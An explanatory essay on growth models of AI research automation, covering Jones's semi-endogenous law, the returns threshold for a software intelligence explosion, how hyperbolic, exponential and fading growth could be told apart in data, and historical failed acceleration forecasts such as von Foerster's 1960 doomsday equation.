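# Testing feedback-loop growth models of AI research automation

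## The feedback loop and the equation behind the forecasts

Feedback-loop growth models of AI research are equations for how fast AI improves when AI systems do some or all of the research. They come from economics, where they describe human researchers improving the technology of a whole economy. Applied to AI, they can produce steady exponential progress, progress that accelerates toward a vertical asymptote, or progress that slows, depending on the values of a few parameters.

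*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Most of the modelling concerns software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, because a better AI system can return to research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would occur if software progress kept accelerating while computing hardware and human labour stayed fixed. Older technologies also have feedback loops, as when better chips run better chip-design tools, but AI may differ in how much of the work passes through the loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with research fully automated, today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated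 workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that this argument requires each better machine to design a still better one. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a chain of improvements can run forever and still slow down if each step gets harder by more than the machine's added ability makes up for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good. The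 growth models replace his certainty with a condition that can be measured.

A forecast can fail even if the growth model behind it is right. Suppose somebody predicts that AI systems will take over all AI research in 2028 and that progress will be ten times faster a year later. If neither happens, the equation may still be correct, because the forecaster may have used a wrong date or parameter value. Falsifying the model requires an observation that the equation rules out for every plausible setting of its parameters, or for settings measured beforehand. For example, a series of doublings that each took longer than the last would count against the model if AI did all the research, hardware stayed fixed, and earlier measurements had put the parameters well within the range that produces acceleration. Those measurements have to come first, because a modeller who adjusts a parameter whenever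 progress slows can fit any history.

Ord raises the harder problem that data cover only part of the curve relating the speed of progress to the level of technology, while whether growth heads for an asymptote depends on the whole curve. Local measurements therefore cannot confirm or exclude an explosion without an assumption about the curve's shape, and that assumption also needs testing.

### Jones's law

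The usual shape comes from the economist Charles I. Jones. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that earlier models clashed with the record of industrialised economies, where research effort had risen without growth speeding up, and proposed a modified version. Economists call it the semi-endogenous growth model. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the technology level. For an economy it is productivity. For AI it is usually software efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.
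- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work at a given moment.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of one researcher. It affects the pace of growth and has no effect on whether growth accelerates.
- λ is the duplication parameter. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 41% faster, because they repeat one another's work or cannot divide it up.
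- β is the idea-difficulty parameter. The larger it is, the more strongly progress gets harder as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β easier to see:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed research staff, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). At β = 1 the growth rate halves; at β = 0.2 it drops by about 13%. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the exponent 1 − β as φ and describes it as the net of two effects. Past discoveries help later researchers, but they also use up the easy finds. When β is between 0 and 1, the help outweighs the depletion, so a fixed staff adds more to A each year, although the percentage growth rate falls. When β is above 1, the yearly additions shrink too. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the law becomes Paul Romer's 1990 model, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, and a constant number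 of researchers keeps A growing exponentially forever.

### Why a steady exponential fits any value of r

Let research labour grow at a steady rate n that comes from outside the model, for instance from hiring. In the growth-rate equation, L^λ then rises at λ × n per year and pushes growth up, while A^β rises at β times the growth rate of A and pushes growth down. The two cancel when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

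In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) derives this as the balanced growth path, on which every variable grows at a constant rate. The path is stable for constant λ and β above 0. If A grows faster than the balanced rate, difficulty rises faster than hiring and growth slows. The opposite happens if A grows more slowly.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. It is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ = 1, integrating Jones's law gives A^β proportional to cumulative effort, so A doubles 1/β times, or r times, with each doubling of that effort. The same holds for other values of λ as long as research labour grows exponentially.

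A steady exponential trend in the past is compatible with any r, which makes it hard to forecast from the trend alone. For example, the number of researchers might double every two years in two fields, while the technology doubles every year in the first and every four years in the second. Then r is 2 in the first field and 0.5 in the second, but both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing at that pace. Real cases differ even more. Jones puts β at about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips and about 3 for the productivity of the US economy. With λ = 1, r is near 5 for transistors and near one third for the economy, yet neither growth rate rose. Estimating r requires a separate record of how fast research effort grew.

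### Closing the loop

In these examples L came from outside. The loop closes when AI systems supply the labour themselves. If A measures how efficiently software runs AI researchers, then a fixed amount of computing power C supports a research staff of

L = C·A

and doubling A doubles the staff without a single new chip. Ord, who sets out this step, traces it back to models by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. Putting it into Jones's law gives

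dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the staff is larger, and by 2^(−β) because new ideas are harder to find.

- If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and the growth rate rises with A. The solution is hyperbolic growth, with a vertical asymptote at a time 1/((λ−β) × g) from now, where g is today's growth rate.
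- If r equals 1, the larger staff exactly offsets the harder ideas, and A grows exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A then grows roughly as time raised to the power 1/(β−λ). This is fading growth: the level passes any mark one cares to name, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the same problem with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises. The values of r below follow from Jones's law with λ = 1.

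| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | asymptote after 8 months |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | exponential growth |
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | fading growth |

The model depends heavily on the step L = C·A, which leaves out human researchers and treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. That equivalence is nearly true by definition for gains in running efficiency. For gains in capability, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The step also determines the units of A, because the threshold is r = 1 only if doubling A doubles the research staff. Measuring the square of A instead would halve β and double r, even though the underlying progress would be the same. Jones's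 law covers only one kind of friction, diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues list three others: limits on data and on compute for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs.

None of the three cases has a ceiling. Diminishing returns in Jones's law are the same at every scale, so by themselves they slow growth without ever stopping it. Modeling growth that levels off requires another assumption, usually a logistic term. Ord's example is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which looks exponential while A is small and levels off at K. Forethought and Chan and colleagues instead expect r itself to drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. On that view, r may be above 1 only for a limited period, so an acceleration that later flattens out would not refute an estimate of r above 1 for the earlier period.

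The power-law form is an assumption. Forethought defends it partly by analogy with experience curves, the finding that in industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, costs fall by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles. But experience curves describe production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that some other relationship might fit AI better and that a mistake here could invalidate the whole analysis. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

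### Direction and speed

The sign of r − 1 matters to forecasters because it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial boost from automation. Forethought supposes that software takes a month to double when AI systems first take over all the research. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the fifth takes 100 days. With r = 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the fifth takes under five days. Even with r = 0.7, software improves roughly 30-fold within the first year, but it improves much less in the years after that. With r = 3, nothing in the model ends the acceleration.

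Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The "total elasticity" in Cunningham and colleagues, which must exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, is the same exponent when AI does all the research. The exponent and the ratio both equal 1 when λ equals β. Otherwise they differ unless β is 1, so an r of 1.25 may describe quite different scenarios in different papers.

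The ratio gives the direction of change, and the difference, λ − β, determines how quickly the change builds up. Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software. Its r of 1.25 is not much lower, but the difference is only 0.08, so by the same calculation a tenfold speedup takes more than six years. The table adds a case with GATE's ratio and a larger λ.

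| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 87% | 31 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 95% | 75 |

The 17-month figure is somewhat suspect because it relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Duplicated work would make the gain less than double. With λ capped at 1 and the ratio unchanged, the wait grows to about 23 months.

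The speed is harder to measure than the direction. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the data determine the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. *GATE*'s documentation therefore treats estimates of the ratio as the most reliable. The model uses a measured ratio of 1.25, sets λ to 0.4, and divides to get β, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. Even if the measured ratio were exactly right, a forecaster would still have to guess λ to predict when anything will happen.

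## What each kind of growth would look like in data

The most direct test is to plot the growth rate of A against the level of A on logarithmic axes. Under Jones's law, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) when AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, so the points lie on a straight line with slope λ − β. A flat line means exponential growth, a rising line hyperbolic growth, and a falling line fading growth. Saturating growth produces a line that is nearly flat while A is far below its ceiling, then bends down as the growth rate drops to zero.

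The same pattern appears in the doubling times and in the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, plotted against the date. Under Jones's law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For hyperbolic growth, 1/g falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the asymptote. The table gives an example of each kind of growth, with a first doubling of six months and, for the saturating curve, a ceiling at 100 times the starting level.

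| Growth | Months taken by successive doublings | Ratio of each to the last | 1/g over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | constant |
| Hyperbolic, λ − β = 0.2 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4, 3.0 | 0.87 | falls in a straight line to zero |
| Fading, λ − β = −0.2 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4, 12.0 | 1.15 | rises in a straight line |
| Saturating (logistic) | 6, 6.1, 6.3, 6.7, 7.7, 11.3, then no more | 1.01, rising to 1.47 | nearly constant, then rises ever faster |

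For the first three doublings, the saturating curve is almost the same as the exponential. By the sixth, it has slowed about as much as the fading curve, and only the changing ratio distinguishes the saturating curve from the fading one.

### Three curves from one starting point

In the hyperbolic case, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months using the unrounded ratio, so the asymptote is about 46 months away. The growth rate rises by only 15% with each doubling of A, so A must double five times before the growth rate doubles. That takes 23 months, half the time to the asymptote, and A rises 32-fold over that period.

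"A doubling time of six months" can mean that the first doubling takes six months, as above, or that A would double in six months if today's growth rate stayed constant. On the second reading, the asymptote comes after 43 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two readings for λ − β = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, where the asymptote comes after 19.0 months on the first reading and 16.7 months on the second.

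The next table compares the hyperbola with an exponential and a logistic curve. All three start at the same level and initially grow at 10.8% a month. The logistic curve's ceiling is again 100.

| Months | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 12 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 38 | 13 | 12 |
| 30 | 183 | 25 | 21 |
| 36 | 1,801 | 49 | 34 |

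Suppose each reading of A may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. An observer who knew the initial growth rate exactly would see the hyperbola leave the exponential's error band after about 16 months and the logistic curve leave it after 37 months.

In practice the observer has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, so the curves take much longer to tell apart. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.6 months stays within 18% of the hyperbola for the first two years, even though the hyperbola's growth rate doubles in that time. If the exponential's rate and starting level are both free, it stays within a factor of 1.5 for 32 months, until 14 months before the asymptote. The logistic curve is just as hard to recognise before it nears its ceiling. After three years it has covered a third of the distance to its ceiling, and a well-chosen exponential still fits it to within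 8%.

Plotting growth rates does not solve this problem, because a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two readings and includes the errors in both. If two readings are six months apart and each is uncertain by 20%, the monthly growth rate is uncertain by nearly 5 percentage points. In the example, one doubling of A raises that rate by only 1.6 points.

Some existing data can be read as either exponential or logistic growth. The evaluation organisation METR had described time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes with 50% success, as growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a logistic curve to the same record. The fit has three free parameters and uses every data point, so no data were left to test its predictions.

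Many readings together distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth better than one does, and Li and colleagues calculate how much better under conditions that favour the observer. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements, each multiplying A by the same factor. The improvements arrive at random times, either at a constant average rate (exponential growth) or at a rate that rises with A (hyperbolic growth). The observer knows the initial rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and decides once between the two kinds of growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The results below are for λ − β = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

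| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months then left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| a doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

We can tell the kinds of growth apart early if progress comes in many small steps, because chance averages out, but only near the end of the process if it comes in a few large jumps. For small accelerations, telling them apart takes about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements, where ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. In the example with λ − β = 0.2, this formula gives a wait of about 15 months for 1% improvements and about 38 months for doublings.

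A real observer would not know the initial rate, and Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that such an observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements as one who did. They also show that if the acceleration may be arbitrarily weak, no test of fixed length can reliably detect it. Nobody knows how large one "improvement" in AI research is, and they treat that size as a free parameter.

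### A step and a compounding loop

A rising growth rate has two different causes, which look alike at first. One is a sudden jump in research labour, for example when a company hands its research to a new AI system. If labour jumps by a factor of m, the growth rate under Jones's law immediately rises by a factor of m^λ, whatever the value of β. With λ = 0.5, a ninefold jump triples the growth rate, which cuts a doubling time of six months to two.

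Later growth depends on where further labour comes from. If the loop is closed and the hardware is fixed, the growth rate scales as A^(λ−β) from its new starting point.

- With λ − β = 0.2 (β = 0.3, r = 1.67), the doublings take 2, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3 months, and the asymptote comes 15 months after the jump.
- With λ − β = −0.2 (β = 0.7, r = 0.71), they take 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 months. After 27 months the growth rate is back where it was before the jump, although A has meanwhile risen 243-fold.

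If the jump happens but the loop stays open, with labour afterwards growing only from outside sources at its old pace, technology's growth rate eventually falls back to its old balanced value, even when r is above 1. On a logarithmic chart, the technology curve ends up parallel to its former path but higher by a factor of m^r, which is 39 for the ninefold jump and r = 1.67.

One observed speed-up, such as the 2026 doubling of pace at Anthropic, does little to distinguish the models, because all of them allow it. The doublings that follow are better evidence if the degree of automation and the hardware are held constant. If doubling times can be measured to within 20%, the second doubling after the jump is weak evidence (1.7 months against 2.3), but the fourth is much stronger (1.3 months against 3.0).

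A sudden step up in the growth rate is fairly easy to see. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests this with simulated data in which the capabilities of AI models suddenly start to improve twice as fast. The method estimates capability from benchmark scores alone and reports an acceleration when the slope after a given date exceeds the earlier slope by a set ratio. It detects the change about three months after it starts, and a fourfold acceleration takes almost as long to detect as a twofold one. Because the simulated change is abrupt, these results do not show that anyone could recognise within three months a growth rate that rises gradually, by 15% per doubling. The calculations of Li and colleagues suggest that this would usually take much longer.

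Gradual automation makes the two causes harder to separate because it is a long series of small steps. The growth rate can climb for years with r below 1 while AI takes over more of the work each month. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. His model has a "reproduction number", by analogy with the spread of a disease. This is the gain in research productivity that an improvement feeds back through the loop, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. If AI does all the research and Jones's law holds, the gain is λ and the rate at which progress gets harder is β, so the reproduction number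 is r.

In Burtsev's model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing r, so a fast-growing field can be well below the threshold. A field that has just crossed it can look ordinary, since the amplification starts from zero and builds up slowly. The delay τ between an improvement and its return to the research process also limits the rate of amplification to ln(r)/τ. With r = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement cannot double in less than about ten months, however many researchers there are. Burtsev recommends estimating the gain and the hardening over successive development cycles, rather than using the slope of a benchmark curve to judge whether a field has crossed the threshold.

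### Acceleration without an asymptote

Under Jones's law, any growth rate that keeps rising with A leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these times:

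t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A has an asymptote at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A^(1.2), the case worked above, it holds. For f(A) = A the integral is infinite and growth is exponential. The interesting case lies between them:

dA/dt = A log A

When dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The solution is double-exponential, A(t) = A₀^(e^t). It has no vertical asymptote because the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite. Ord thinks the equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learn a little from one another's work. Changing the function slightly to f(A) = A(log A)² meets the blow-up condition and gives the solution an asymptote.

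Early data could easily mislead an observer about which kind of growth is occurring. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes six months, double-exponential growth gives doubling times of 6, 3.5, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6 months. These shrink much faster than the hyperbola's 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months, but only the hyperbola has an asymptote. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before stays at 0.87 for the hyperbola, while for the double exponential it rises from 0.59 toward 1, and the doubling times add up to an infinite total.

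In the differential equation an improvement feeds back instantly. Real feedback takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. Trip number n around the loop takes a generation time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to the level, and his theorem says that A has an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

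- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity

Each trip around the loop adds a finite amount, so the level can reach infinity only after infinitely many trips. Those trips fit into a finite period only if their durations have a finite sum. The level must also grow without bound over those trips, because infinitely many increases can still add up to a finite total.

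If generation times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, they add up to 24 months, so A has an asymptote even if every generation adds the same fixed amount to it. If generation n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however large the improvements are. There is also no asymptote if generation times stop falling at some minimum, even one day.

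A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't imply that A will become infinite at a finite date, because the generation time may not be shrinking. Suppose every generation takes six months and successive generations improve A by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, but A is finite at every date. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous model in which research labour depends on the level of A some fixed time earlier. Any such delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, growth becomes double-exponential in the long run. For example, with r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

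Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A program that manages an AI model's work can be rewritten in seconds, but repeated rewrites would soon stop helping unless the model also improved. Better training runs take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. On this view, a strong loop would by default produce super-exponential growth without an asymptote, which the models built on Jones's law cannot produce.

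Ord's example is a series of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises by 10 percentage points every month and A grows as e^(0.05t²), which has no asymptote, though many readers would take the series for the start of a hyperbola. Plotting 1/g shows the difference. A hyperbola with growth rates of 10% and 20% in successive months would have 1/g values of 10 and 5 and would reach zero one month later. In Ord's series the third value is 3.3, so the line is flattening. Even so, compounding these rising rates for twelve months multiplies A by about 310.

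Ord's own guess at the course of an intelligence explosion has several phases.

| Phase | What happens | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | humans do the research | constant |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time | rising |
| 2 | research is fully automated and the generation time has reached its minimum | constant, much higher |
| 3 | A approaches its ceiling | falling to zero |

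Data from the middle of phase 1 would fit a hyperbola well, but by phase 2 the whole record would look like a step between two exponentials. Burtsev's model yields a related sequence because he assumes that research gets harder without limit as A nears the most that a given approach to AI can deliver. The reproduction number can then exceed 1 for a time but must later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise allow for "growth spurts", in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds over only part of the curve. METR (2026), a research note by two of the same economists, lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. The two economists find none of the reasons overwhelming and do not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

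### Limits on inference, and claims that stay testable

Ord warns that we cannot tell from local measurements whether an asymptote lies ahead unless we assume a functional form. This is because the integral in the blow-up condition runs over all levels of A up to infinity, and growth beyond the measured range can be much faster or slower than growth within it.

Data may do little to distinguish growth that has a vertical asymptote from growth that does not. Suppose A rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Under dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate doubles over that range. Under a power law with λ − β = 0.1, it also doubles, to within a fraction of a percent. If the two growth rates start out equal, they never differ by more than about 6% along the way. After this thousandfold rise, an observer with excellent measurements would still not know which kind of growth it was. The difference becomes clear only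 later, when A has risen by another factor of a thousand and the power law predicts a growth rate a third higher.

Ord counts returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited evidence against one. He would also consider evidence on how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. The growth models remain testable if the claim concerns acceleration over a stated range and period rather than where the curve eventually goes. One such claim is that while A rises 32-fold, with hardware, human labour and the share of automated work held constant, its growth rate will at least double. Jones's law implies this if λ − β is at least 0.2. A growth rate that stayed flat over those five doublings would count against the power law with that exponent, whatever happened at higher levels of A.

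A prediction that the growth rate will rise should state a minimum size for the rise. Without one, it is almost impossible to refute, because growth with a very small positive λ − β looks exponential for years. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for r that matches the wide interval from one published estimate. Among the cases with r above 1, the asymptote has a 15% chance of being more than five years away and a 7% chance of being more than ten years away.

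The claim also requires holding the inputs fixed or correcting for them. If the number of chips running AI researchers triples every year and λ is 0.5, the growth rate of A rises by 73% a year even when λ equals β, where the loop alone would give steady exponential growth. A plot of the growth rate against A that didn't account for the added chips would show a rising line, which could be mistaken for the start of an explosion. The conclusion also depends on how capability is scored, since a curve that bends upward on one scale can be straight on another.

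The predicted date of an asymptote is a poor test of a growth model. In the model of Li and colleagues, with λ − β = 0.39, a doubling time of 4.5 months and improvements that each double A, the asymptote is expected in 19 months, but chance alone spreads the central 90% of outcomes from 10 to 32 months. A forecaster could therefore have the right model even if the predicted date passes without an asymptote. Comparing the lengths of the next few doublings with predictions stated in advance gives an earlier and more informative test.

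Developers can record generation times directly, without an agreed scale of intelligence. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues say today's large training runs take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. If the reported times stopped falling while A kept rising, that would be evidence against an approaching asymptote, but double-exponential growth would still be possible.

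## World population and economic growth: predicted accelerations that did not come

Researchers predicted accelerating growth long before AI systems did any research, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check. In 1960, three members of an electrical engineering department calculated that world population would become infinite in November 2026. Around 1990, several economists published theories in which growth speeds up as more people do research. In the 2010s, the Yale economist William Nordhaus searched US statistics for signs that computing was about to push the economy into runaway growth.

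### More researchers, the same growth rate

In the theories of Paul Romer, of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = δL

This is Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = 0. Doubling the research staff permanently doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. The theorists assumed a constant workforce, but real workforces grow, which makes the growth rate in the equation rise without limit.

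*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) proposes a simple check. If a country's growth rate has stayed level for a long time, any factor that permanently raises growth must also have stayed level, or something else must have cancelled its effect. The US growth rate looks roughly level. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, overestimates income per person in 1987 by only about 5%. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% from then until 1987.

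The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under the equation above, the US increase should have raised the growth rate fivefold, from around 2% a year to around 10%. Instead, productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Research staff grew in all four countries, and combining them gives the same result. The combined test matters because ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit.

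US growth statistics are too noisy for Jones to have rejected a theory that predicted a 50% rise in the growth rate, but they do rule out a fivefold rise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, which would double the growth rate.

Jones also tested an older family of models in which growth depends on the share of income a country invests. In data from industrialised countries, a permanent rise in that share raised growth for at most eight to ten years. Income then remained higher but grew at its old pace.

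In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones repaired the model by letting β be greater than zero, so that a growing research staff is compatible with a steady growth rate. The number of US researchers grew by just over 4% a year after 1950 while income per person grew by 1.9%, which puts r at roughly 0.45. In the repaired model, subsidising research speeds up growth for a while and leaves a country permanently richer, but no longer affects the long-run growth rate.

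Economists dropped the assumption that ideas never get harder to find, but they kept the idea that research drives growth and found more than one way to revise the models. In a rival version, a larger economy makes more kinds of products and research spreads more thinly over them, so growth depends on the share of people who do research. That version is hard to reconcile with the same record. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, reports that the research share of the US workforce roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Growth was 1.95% a year in that period, compared with 1.75% from 1870 to 1929.

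### The doomsday equation

The 1960 prediction came from the University of Illinois physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might become better at overcoming natural limits. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population N, collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

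N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

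The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points to the stated error of 5.5 years either way. That margin has not run out, but the equation has already failed, because population growth has been slowing for more than half a century. Today's population is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

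The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2005 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% | 1.0% |

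The equation was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail only around 1993, according to the bdnews24 article *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead of the equation's schedule in 1994.

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, nearly two decades before the population itself fell below the formula's prediction. In 1980 there were still about a tenth more people than predicted, so anyone comparing only totals would have thought the formula's predictions were slightly too low. According to the formula, the reciprocal of the growth rate should have been falling, but it rose from about 48 years in 1965 to 56 in 1980.

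The mechanism stopped working when better technology no longer led to more births. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. In the mid-twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and food production cut death rates in many countries while birth rates were still high, so population grew faster than the formula predicted. Birth rates fell soon afterwards. James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, gives a present figure of about 2.2 births per woman and a UN projection that the world will drop below replacement level, the rate that keeps a population constant, around 2050. An analysis described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that it probably already has.

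Rising income now tends to go with fewer children. *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (Turner, 2025) describes this pattern as consistent over the past half-century in prosperous societies with well-educated women. Extra wealth still funds more technology but no longer leads to a larger population.

Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but less fair to the paper. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population constant, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Rocha, who discussed the work with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the projection was a tongue-in-cheek warning that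 humanity should act before the planet's limits took effect.

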